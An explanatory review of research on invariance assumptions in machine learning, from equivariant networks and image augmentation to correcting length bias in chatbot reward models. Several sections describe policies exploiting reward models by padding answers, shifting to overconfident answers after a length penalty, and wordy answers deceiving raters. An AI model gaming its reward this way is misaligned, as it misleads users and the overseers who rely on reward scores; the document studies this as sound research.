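A network could in principle limit the harm by reporting low confidence, for instance 50% on every 6 and 9, which would warn the user. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) extends the bounds to calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. In the paper's experiments, a mismatch between the model's symmetry and the data's could also worsen calibration, so designers can't rely on the warning.

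### Symmetries that lead outside the data

A declared symmetry can be true for some inputs and false for others, so Wang and colleagues classify each pair of an input and a transformation:

- The symmetry is correct if the transformed input also occurs in the data and has the matching answer. A 0 turned upside down is still a 0.
- It is incorrect if the transformed input occurs but has a different answer, as with 6 and 9.
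- It is extrinsic if the transformed input never occurs. An upside-down 4 is not a digit that anybody prints.

Only incorrect pairs count toward the error bound. Extrinsic pairs cannot force a mistake on the data at hand, because the transformed input is not in the data and so cannot conflict with the original. They do affect how hard the task is to learn, and there is evidence that they can make it easier or harder.

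Wang and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify the angle, a multiple of 45 degrees, by which three coloured ducks had turned between two images. With the camera at an oblique angle, rotating a whole image produced a view that could not occur in the data, so invariance to image rotation was extrinsic. The rotation-invariant network still outperformed an ordinary one under every extrinsic disturbance in the comparison, especially when training images were scarce.

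The researchers then made the symmetry incorrect by reversing the sign of the angle whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one, since a rotation can change which duck is on the left. Reversing the sign makes no difference to angles of 0 and 180 degrees, so p was 1 for a quarter of the cases and 0.5 for the rest. The symmetric network's ceiling was therefore 62.5%. Its results matched that figure, and the ordinary network did better.

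In the 2023 experiments, an extrinsic symmetry lowered a robot's success rate. The robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, in a workspace whose two sides differed only in their shades of grey. Its policy treated left and right as mirror images, a symmetry that was extrinsic because no mirrored scene occurred in the data. The policy could not distinguish left from right directly, so it had to learn which shades belonged to which side. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network. Wang and colleagues leave open how to tell in advance whether an extrinsic symmetry will help.

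Whether a symmetry is extrinsic also depends on the system's inputs, which the theory assumes have the same distribution in use as in training. For example, invariance to the laptop's position is extrinsic while the laptop stays in one place but may become incorrect once somebody moves it. Masked IRL's soft mask carries a similar risk because it changes one number at a time and so imposes invariance on many states that the demonstrations never contained.

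### Changing the training data

Data augmentation is a softer and far more common method. Developers add altered copies of training examples and keep the original labels, which teaches the model that the alteration makes no difference. Consistency training applies a related idea to prompts for language models. Images are usually cropped at random, so the network trains on only part of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of it. Developers who do this are in effect assuming that it doesn't matter which part of an object is visible.

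That is close enough to the truth for most objects, but a small crop of a car may show only a wheel and still be labeled "car". ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, also has a class called "wheel". A network trained on such crops tends to classify pictures of wheels as "car".

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun reported in 2022 that strong augmentation could lower accuracy on individual ImageNet classes by as much as 20% while raising the average. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that faulty labels explain much of this loss. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and cropping only changed which of the two labels the network predicted. When they accepted any label that human annotators judged correct, the average drop for the 50 worst-affected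 classes shrank from about 5 points to 1, and no class lost more than 11. Their measure compares strong cropping with each class's best result at any crop setting, so it can never show a gain, and chance alone will make some classes look harmed.

Only part of the harm was an artefact. About 16% of the confusions behind the largest drops were between practically identical classes like the sunglasses, and 21% were between things that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard. Another 53% were between similar but distinct objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. The remaining 10% were plain mistakes between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

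The table gives accuracy in percent on the original labels, so part of the gap in the middle column comes from ambiguous names. "Mild" means each crop covered at least 60% of the picture.

| Cropping during training | All 1,000 classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8 | 53.9 | 78.0 |
| Mild for every class | 74.7 | 59.1 | 75.5 |
| Strong, but none for the harmed classes | 76.1 | 43.0 | 77.9 |
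| Strong, but adjusted for the classes causing confusion | 76.7 | 56.3 | 77.8 |

A developer who looked only at the first column would choose strong cropping for every class. Balestriero and colleagues had tried not cropping the classes that suffer from it, and accuracy on those classes fell much further. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that crops of cars mislead the network about wheels, so a developer who wants to protect accuracy on "wheel" has to change how pictures labelled "car" are cropped.

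Their own remedy adjusts the cropping for classes that attract false positives, meaning pictures from other classes that the network wrongly assigns to them. They took the 50 classes whose false positives grew most under strong cropping and set the cropping for each to the strength that caused the fewest total errors. This recovered nearly half of the 5.2 points that the harmed classes had lost and lowered average accuracy by about 0.1 points. They advise developers who want to find such harm to train a second model with milder augmentation and compare the two models' mistakes class by class.

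*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) reports that augmentation methods that blend several training images into one also have class-dependent effects. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) presents a training method that reduces these effects and reports results on five datasets.

A model can also learn from the data how far to alter each class. In *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs*, Mahan, Kvinge and Doster (2021) rotated handwritten digits by any angle, except for 6s and 9s, which they rotated by at most 45 degrees. A method that learns one range of rotation for all digits learned a range of about 120 degrees either way, which is far too wide for a 6, and often still classified a 6 as a 6 after it had turned past 90 degrees. A version with a separate range for each digit learned to keep 6s and 9s nearly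 upright and scored 97.5%, against 96.9% for the single range. In a second test, where the ranges differed less and none was wide enough to turn a 6 into a 9, the single range did slightly better (98.6% against 98.2%).

Class-dependent invariance is also circular, because the right amount of rotation depends on which digit the image shows, which is what the model has to predict. Mahan and colleagues handle this by having the network first guess the digit from the original image, then averaging its outputs over rotations suited to that guess.

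### When small changes matter

Security researchers also build invariance into models, to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. In the best-known kind, the alteration is too slight for a person to notice. The usual defence is to train the classifier to give the same answer for a training image and every image within some distance ε of it, on the assumption that no change smaller than ε matters.

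*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) described the opposite of the usual adversarial attack. The alteration changes what the image shows, but the classifier's answer stays the same. The researchers built a network that can run backwards from its outputs to an image, and separated the outputs that determine the class from the rest. They then combined the class outputs of one picture with the remaining outputs of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second picture, but the network assigned it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. A similar attack worked on a standard network that cannot run backwards.

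Nobody had declared anything irrelevant in that case. Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem partly to the standard training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 follow-up by Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, gives two simple cases that suggest how a defence can make a classifier ignore even more changes that matter. In the trivial case, a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust but useless. In the other, a classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white. This makes it ignore most small disturbances, but the rounding can also erase a faint alteration that turns a 1 into a 4 for a human reader.

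Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the effect in trained models. They limited the size of the alteration because the attack is trivial without a limit, since any 3 that a model misreads as an 8 would count as an altered 8. They used MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, because it was then the only image task on which models had achieved strong robustness.

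For each of 100 test digits, their algorithm searched the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then changed the test digit to look more like that image, within a set limit. One version limited how many pixels could change, and another let every pixel change by up to ε, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The researchers also altered 50 digits by hand for each version. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a digit other than the original.

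With the limit on the number of pixels, 55 of the 100 attacks succeeded, changing a median of 25 pixels. With ε = 0.4, 37% of the automatic attacks and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded. With ε = 0.3, the rates were 21% and 26%.

Tramèr and colleagues then ran classifiers on the altered images that people now read as different digits. At ε = 0.4, an undefended network agreed with the people on 51% of them, while a defended model called Binary-ABS agreed on 8%. Every robust model they tested did worse than the undefended one, and the models trained to withstand larger disturbances were more vulnerable.

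The most telling result concerns a model whose developers had proved that it would keep the original, correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any change up to ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it matched the human labels only 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but the guarantee covered changes that turn one digit into another, so a model could satisfy it only by mislabelling those altered digits.

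A smaller ε reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because some harmless changes are larger than some harmful ones. In one of the paper's ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the picture by the same numerical distance as random noise that nobody would notice. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance under which same-label images are always closer than different-label ones is as hard as the classification task. A designer who could state exactly which changes are irrelevant would therefore not need the classifier.

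Ordinary testing does not expose the error, because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, and the test set contains few of the in-between shapes on which the models fail. In such data, crude features that survive large disturbances can be fairly predictive, as the number of bright pixels is for an 8. Training with small rotations and shifts, which really are irrelevant, made robust models agree with people more often, but those trained against large disturbances still agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

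In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), Rauter, Nocker and colleagues later reproduced the trade-off on MNIST and found a partial remedy. Robustness training raised accuracy on imperceptibly altered digits from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered it from 80.0% to 57.9% on digits whose meaning had changed. Training on both kinds at once gave accuracies of 79.0% and 71.0%, respectively. Training on them one after the other worked less well.

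Ten people labelled by hand the 500 changed digits used in the combined training. When Rauter and colleagues retrained an undefended network with labels from the attack algorithm instead, its accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%.

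## Reward models told to ignore the length of an answer

Reward models for chatbots tend to give long answers high scores, so a policy trained on those scores learns to write long ones. Developers have corrected reward models on the assumption that length should not affect the score. These corrections stop the scores from tracking length, but several also make the reward model worse at predicting which answer people prefer.

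### How length gets into the score

A reward model for text is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns a question and an answer into a single number, r. To fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the probability of each choice depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

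When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will choose the first. A lead of 1 raises this to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training minimises the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. This loss doesn't depend on why a person chose an answer, so the model can learn to give weight to any property that helps predict the choices.

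Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that in WebGPT, a dataset of human choices between answers to open-ended questions, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. A reward model that could see only which answer was longer would do best to give that answer a modest bonus of ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. Yet when the team scored sets of eight answers to the same question, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72.

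A small bonus for length can dominate the score if a reward model has learned little else, and this model picked the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time. Singhal and colleagues tracked each pair of answers through several rounds of training. For most pairs, the gap between the two scores stayed close to zero. The model became confident mostly on pairs where the longer answer was preferred. Most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred. Length seems to be an easy feature that the model learns before harder ones such as accuracy.

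Reinforcement learning then exploits the bonus, because a policy can easily lengthen its answers. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). Only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher scores among answers of similar length. Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. Language models judged the answers in place of humans, and they may favour long answers too.

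Singhal and colleagues do not conclude that length is irrelevant, since a longer answer may be more informative. Reward models go wrong by keeping the part of the length bonus that an answer could also get through padding.

### Ways of taking it out

The most direct correction is to change the data. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by difference in length, in steps of ten tokens, and discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often in each group. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length went from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. Even so, the policy trained on the balanced reward model beat the standard one 57% of the time, with answers of 148 tokens instead of 257. On a third dataset, where a language model had generated the preferences,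 the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so balancing the data doesn't always remove a reward model's preference for longer answers.

Another change to the data did less damage. It paired an answer that people had rejected with a good answer to an unrelated question, and labelled the rejected answer as better because it was at least on topic. This halved the correlation on WebGPT, to 0.35, and accuracy rose slightly, to 62.5%.

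Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, keep all the data and split the score instead. Their reward model has two output layers, or heads, one for quality (Q) and one for length (L). Training fits the sum of the two to people's choices while minimising an extra term:

|ρ(Q, length)| − ρ(L, length)

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The term is lowest when Q has no correlation with length and L correlates perfectly with it. A further penalty keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they draw on different parts of the model's internal representation. The developers discard the length head before reinforcement learning begins.

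On a dataset of conversations, this reduced the correlation between reward and length to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight college students then compared answers of similar length and preferred those from policies trained with ODIN to those from policies trained with a simple penalty per token. (Their instructions listed brevity among the things to value.)

Developers can also correct the scores after training. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as true quality plus a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias by fitting a smooth curve to the average score at each length in a large set of scored answers, then subtract the curve from the scores. Suppose answers of 1,000 characters average 2.0 and answers of 2,000 characters average 3.0. A 1,000-character answer that scores 2.4 is 0.4 above its average,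 and a 2,000-character answer that scores 3.1 is only 0.1 above, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

The method needs no retraining and can process 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the average strength of the correlation with length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by 3.11 points on average when the researchers combined the method with a fixed penalty on length. But the subtraction is correct only under an invariance that Huang and colleagues openly assume: among pairs of answers with any two given lengths, the true difference in quality averages zero. If longer answers really are better on average, the curve includes that advantage and the subtraction removes it.

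### Causal reward models and the list of spurious features

Balancing, ODIN and calibration all require a designer to first identify length as a problem. Designers can't identify every such feature in advance, and a policy can exploit the ones they miss. Two recent methods try to remove this requirement by separating the features that cause an answer to be good from those that merely correlate with quality.

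*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Crome. A language model lists the attributes that ought to determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. These counterfactual pairs teach the reward model to respond to the listed attributes. To teach it to ignore everything else, the developers place two existing answers under an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. The loss for a tie, −½[ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)], is lowest when d, the difference between the two answers' scores, is zero.

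Two answers about volcanoes are equally useless as replies to a question about tax, however long they are. Labelling them a tie therefore doesn't directly teach the model that length is irrelevant when the question is about volcanoes, which may be an advantage. Srivastava and colleagues also tried rewriting an answer in different words and labelling the two versions a tie, but a rewrite can accidentally change the substance. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%, though that figure doesn't isolate the effect of length.

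Crome's theory fits length less well than its results suggest. Its main theorem assumes that the spurious attributes are not consequences of the attributes that matter. Length often is a consequence of them, because explaining something more fully takes more words. Srivastava and colleagues themselves give length as an example of a feature that changes with clarity.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, which splits the model's internal representation of an answer into a causal part and a non-causal part and computes the reward from the causal part alone. It uses no counterfactual pairs. During training, a second predictor learns to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, while the representation is adjusted to make those predictions fail. Other terms in the training objective keep the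 causal part small and require the two parts together to preserve the original information. On mathematics problems, the average reward hardly varied with the length of the answer. Accuracy on the main test sets was 70.1%, compared with 67.9% for a standard reward model.

Yang and colleagues object that ODIN and an earlier causal method require somebody to specify the spurious variables. Crome and their own method, CausalRM, avoid that requirement, but both still need some basis for deciding what is irrelevant. Crome uses a language model's list of merits and treats everything missing from the list as spurious. If the list omits "the right amount of detail for a beginner", the reward model may learn to ignore a feature that matters. CausalRM relies on the recorded choices, so if length helps to predict them, nothing in the training objective prevents the causal part from encoding length.

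### Evidence of overcorrection

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that corrections for length bias go wrong by treating length the same way in every question. In their examples, a person who asks for an explanation "like I'm five" probably wants more words than one who asks what makes garlic spicy. They trained reward models on WebGPT, divided the test pairs into "length-neutral" and "length-sensitive" ones, and measured the failure rate, which is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the rejected answer higher.

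| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures, length-neutral | Failures, length-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Balanced data | 0.59 | −0.11 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| ODIN | 0.58 | −0.07 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Prompt-dependent weight | 0.63 | −0.02 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

Balancing and ODIN greatly reduced failures on the length-neutral pairs, but they more than doubled failures on the length-sensitive ones, and overall accuracy fell.

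The last row is Bu and colleagues' own method. It keeps separate heads for quality and length, as ODIN does, but puts the length head back with a weight that depends on the question:

score = quality(question, answer) + weight(question) × length score(question, answer)

A third head reads the question and sets the weight. For the request to explain something to a five-year-old, the weight should be large, so a longer answer scores higher. For the garlic question, it should be close to zero. Training fits all three heads to people's choices at once. The extra head adds less than 1% to the running time. On WebGPT, the method was slightly more accurate than the uncorrected model and clearly more accurate than the other two corrections.

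They then trained a policy on each reward model and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the policy trained on the uncorrected one. The prompt-dependent policy, whose answers averaged 228 tokens, won 37% of the comparisons and lost 28%. ODIN's policy averaged 206 tokens, winning 28% and losing 31%, and the balanced policy averaged 125 tokens, winning 25% and losing 45%. Of the three, the policies with longer answers did better. A preference for long answers in GPT-4o could explain some of that ranking, but it could not easily explain why the prompt-dependent policy beat the uncorrected one, whose answers averaged 261 tokens.

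### What the two subsets measure

Bu and colleagues labeled a pair of answers "length-neutral" if people chose the shorter one and "length-sensitive" otherwise. The labels don't measure how much detail a question calls for, although their names suggest that they do. The garlic question would count as length-sensitive if the better answer happened to be longer.

This makes the failure rates much harder to interpret. A model that always picks the longer answer fails on every length-neutral pair and on almost no length-sensitive ones. A model that guesses at random fails on half of each. So reducing a preference for length will tend to lower failures on length-neutral pairs and raise them on length-sensitive ones, even if the preference was pure bias. The rise from 0.19 to 0.44 does not by itself show that the corrections made the models ignore something people care about.

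Chen and colleagues had already published the same split for ODIN. On their data, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% when the longer answer was preferred and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% when the shorter one was. They take the more balanced figures as a sign of less length bias, while Bu and colleagues see a stronger form of the same pattern as overcorrection.

If the two subsets are equally hard, a model with no preference for length should fail equally often on both. Balancing and ODIN fail a little more often when the longer answer won. This suggests that they overcorrect into a slight preference for short answers, which agrees with their slightly negative correlations with length. The prompt-dependent method still prefers long answers, although its correlation with length is almost exactly zero. This is possible if the correlation pools answers to different questions, while each failure concerns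 two answers to the same question.

The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on how anyone divides the pairs. It indicates that length, or something removed along with it, helped predict people's choices. The figures call for a little caution, because the share of length-sensitive pairs calculated from each row's accuracy and failure rates ranges from 50% to 61%, although all four models should have faced the same pairs. If the share was 55.7%, as Singhal and colleagues found for WebGPT, the failure rates would still rank the four models in the same order.

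Further tests support only part of Bu and colleagues' case. Their method beat balancing and ODIN on two other datasets and with two other base models. But it beat the uncorrected model in only one of those four tests, on a set of conversations (65.1% accuracy against 63.4%). It did worse on Stack Exchange questions (59.1% against 60.7%) and slightly worse with both other base models. A weight that depends on the question does less harm than removing length altogether, but it may still reduce accuracy somewhat.

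The best evidence that the right weight for length varies comes from a test that doesn't use the disputed subsets. The test used questions from four online forums, including ones on cooking and legal advice, and lengthened one answer in each pair while shortening the other. The prompt-dependent model was more sensitive to these changes on forums where human ratings rose more strongly with length, while ODIN's sensitivity was low on all four.

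### A bias in the opposite direction

Mathematics provides a cleaner test, because an answer can get longer and still be correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) created three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The first was correct and concise, averaging 171 words. The second was incorrect and about as long, averaging 184 words. The third was the correct answer rewritten by a language model to be much longer, averaging 477 words. A reward model should score each correct answer above the incorrect one, and should do so as often for the long answer as for the concise one.

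The five reward models tested were DeBERTa, from 2023, and four recent models near the top of the rankings. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model preferred the correct answer, before and after a correction described below.

| Reward model | Concise: before | Concise: after | Verbose: before | Verbose: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
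| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias toward longer answers. It could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, and it did well when the correct answer was verbose only because it favored verbosity. The four newer models are biased toward shorter answers. The AllenAI model, for instance, preferred the correct answer 81% of the time when it was concise but only 56% of the time when it was verbose, so it often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

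Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. This is plausible, but they did not compare the same model trained with and without the curation. Yang and colleagues give some reason for doubt, because their three baseline reward models, trained on mathematics answers without a correction for length, also scored long answers lower. Perhaps long solutions to mathematics problems are wrong more often, in which case a reward model could learn from the data alone to score them lower.

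The correction works on the model's internal representation of an answer, a long list of numbers h. Fein and colleagues average h over the verbose correct answers and over the concise correct ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then remove whatever part of h lies along it:

h_new = h − (p·h)p

The usual final layer computes the reward from h_new. The formula removes the direction, so it works against a bias of either sign. It almost closed DeBERTa's gap and reduced the gap in all four newer models, whose accuracy on concise answers changed by less than one point. DeBERTa then performed at about chance in both cases, since removing its bias could not give it any mathematical ability.

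This hard constraint also removes anything else that distinguishes the verbose answers from the concise ones, such as fuller explanations. The harm seems small. On RewardBench2, a broader test, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### What should the correction aim for?

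The corrections disagree partly because they have different targets. Chen and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, want scores that do not correlate with length. Fein and colleagues ask only that length make no difference between equally correct answers, and they reject neutrality about length in general. Bu and colleagues want length to count as much as people want it to for each question.

A reward model can ignore length among equally correct answers and still give scores that correlate with length. Suppose that 70% of long answers and 50% of short ones are correct, and that the model gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every incorrect one. Long answers then average 0.7 and short ones 0.5. Calibration would remove the correlation by subtracting those averages, but this would create a penalty on length, because a correct long answer would score 0.3 and a correct short one 0.5.

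Fein and colleagues' results include a real case of this conflict. On RewardBench2, the newer models' scores rose with length, even though the same models penalised verbose mathematics answers. The correction raised the correlation between score and length from 0.37 to 0.44 for the AllenAI model, and slightly for the other three. It therefore made these models worse by that measure, although it improved them on the mathematics test.

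Zero correlation is the easiest target to measure, because it needs only scores and word counts, but it is right only if quality doesn't vary with length. The target of fixed correctness avoids that assumption, but it needs answers that somebody can check. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing. Fixed correctness also can't show which of two correct answers is better, which is what the person asking for a simple explanation cares about.

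Matching people's preferences covers those cases, but it treats every preference in the data as legitimate. Chen and colleagues warn that a well-formatted, wordy but less helpful answer can deceive human evaluators. The data looks the same whether a rater picks a long answer because it explains more or because it looks thorough. A reward model that learns how much people like length for each kind of question will learn from both kinds of choice, and measuring how accurately it predicts raters' choices won't separate the two.

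## Where optimization goes after a feature is removed from a reward

The tests of length corrections described so far mostly looked at the reward model, but a policy trained on the corrected scores may respond by changing something else. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study cases where a correction aimed at one feature moves the policy along another feature that shouldn't count either, without improving its outputs. They call this reward bias substitution. The theorem about incomplete objectives concerned a fixed proxy, whereas in these cases developers edit the proxy to remove a known bias.

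### Subtracting a feature

The first step is to define how much a reward relies on a feature. Take a set of prompts and answers, the audit data, and measure several features of each answer, φ₁ to φ_K, such as its length and how confident it sounds. Then find the weights that best reproduce the reward model's score r as a weighted sum:

r ≈ g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + … + g_Kφ_K

"Best" means the smallest average squared error. The weight gᵢ is the linear reliance of the reward on feature i. The correction subtracts that feature's share of the score:

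r′ = r − gᵢφᵢ

If a developer refits the weights to r′ on the same data, gᵢ is exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged. A check of the targeted feature on the audit data is therefore guaranteed to pass. Real corrections are less exact, but they also aim to reduce reliance on a targeted feature. Huang and colleagues subtract a curve, and Fein and colleagues remove a direction from the model's internal representation.

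Reinforcement learning works on different data. It typically maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting policy. The best possible result gives each answer the probability

π(answer) ∝ π_start(answer) · exp(r(answer)/β)

so answers with high scores become more common. The features of those answers can be distributed very differently from the features in the audit data, and it is the policy's answers that users see.

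### A worked example

Let length and confidence each have a variance of 1 in the starting policy's answers, with a correlation of −0.5, because hedging takes words. The reward has a weight of 2 on length and 1 on confidence, and β is 1. If the features are normally distributed, optimization shifts their means by the covariance matrix times the weights, divided by β:

- Before the correction, length moves by 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and confidence by −0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 0.
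- After it, with the length weight at zero, length moves by −0.5 × 1 = −0.5, and confidence by 1 × 1 = 1.0.

The weight on confidence was 1 all along. The reward for length had led the policy to write long, hedged answers, and the hedging happened to cancel the effect of the reward for sounding confident. A developer who watched only the original policy would not have seen a problem with confidence.

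Confidence still rises under a smaller correction that, unlike the previous one, doesn't push length below where it started. If the developer lowers the length weight only to 0.5, which is just enough to bring the correlation between reward and length to zero, length stays the same and confidence rises by 0.75.

### Why audit scores cannot separate the outcomes

Whether these changes do harm depends on what people care about. Suppose the true reward consists only of a third feature, accuracy. The proxy gives accuracy a weight of 1, and in the starting policy accuracy is uncorrelated with confidence. Removing the length weight of 2 changes each feature's mean by −2 times its covariance with length. Mean length falls by 2 whatever the starting policy, but the changes in the other means depend on the starting policy.

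| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.6 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +0.6 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 | 0 | Substitution, neutral |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +1.0 | −0.6 | Substitution, harmful |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

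The outcome classes come from Lamparth and colleagues, who sort corrections by whether the true reward rose or fell and whether any spurious feature other than the target changed. In contaminated success, the outputs improve while a second bias grows, which makes it the easiest outcome to mistake for success.

Their main theorem follows almost directly from a table like this one. Suppose length, confidence and accuracy are all uncorrelated across a benchmark's answers. The benchmark, the reward model and the correction are the same in every row, so every score computed from them is also the same, including ranking accuracy, win rates and the reliance on length. Attaching the true reward to each benchmark answer doesn't help, since those rewards are the same in every row too. The rows differ only in the starting policy, and the benchmark contains no information about it.

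The theorem applies only when the audit data comes from a source other than the starting policy, as is standard for reward model benchmarks. If the audit answers are sampled from the starting policy and β is known, a developer can estimate what the optimized policy would do by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). This estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy concentrates on answers the starting policy rarely gives.

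Benchmarks can still be useful predictors despite the theorem. In experiments by Wen and colleagues (2025), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, a reward model's benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well the model picked the best of several answers, and of 0.61 with the quality of a policy trained on it. These correlations are respectable for comparing reward models in general, but a developer can't use them to determine which row of the table a particular correction is in.

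Benchmarks that only rank answers also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but it has the same effect on the trained policy as halving β. Corrections usually change the spread of the scores. In the two-feature example, removing the length weight lowers the standard deviation of the reward from about 1.73 to 1. If the developer then scales the scores back up to their old spread, confidence rises by 1.73 instead of 1.0.

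A second theorem shows that two measurements are enough to determine the class: the change in true reward and the change in the mean of each untargeted spurious feature. Both compare the outputs of a policy optimized with the correction to those of a policy optimized without it. The proof is short because these measurements define the classes. In practice they are hard to obtain, since they require a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of the features that might change.

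### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution happens in a language model by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, against the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens of the answer. They did four training runs at each setting, each with a different random seed and 600 steps long.

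They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, where the model must produce a fact and state the probability that the fact is right. The last row of the table is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
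| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct answer has higher confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the larger penalty, answers became shorter and multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU held steady, but the policy got many more trivia questions wrong and stated slightly more confidence in its answers. A developer who checked quality only with MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

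Reinforcement learning can damage calibration by itself, so the runs without a penalty serve as a control. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that rewarding a model only for correct answers makes its confidence less reliable, because that reward doesn't discourage guessing. In the runs without the penalty, accuracy and confidence both stayed about where they began, so the penalty caused the damage.

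It is less clear that the damage came from optimization shifting to confidence. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the length penalty and by 0.43 with the larger penalty, but lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase. The researchers explain the result by saying that reward models score confident answers higher and that a length penalty removes hedges. Other work supports both claims. But the researchers did not measure refusals or test whether the reward depended more on confidence in the penalised policies' answers. The results could be much the same if the penalty made the model worse at recalling facts for some other reason.

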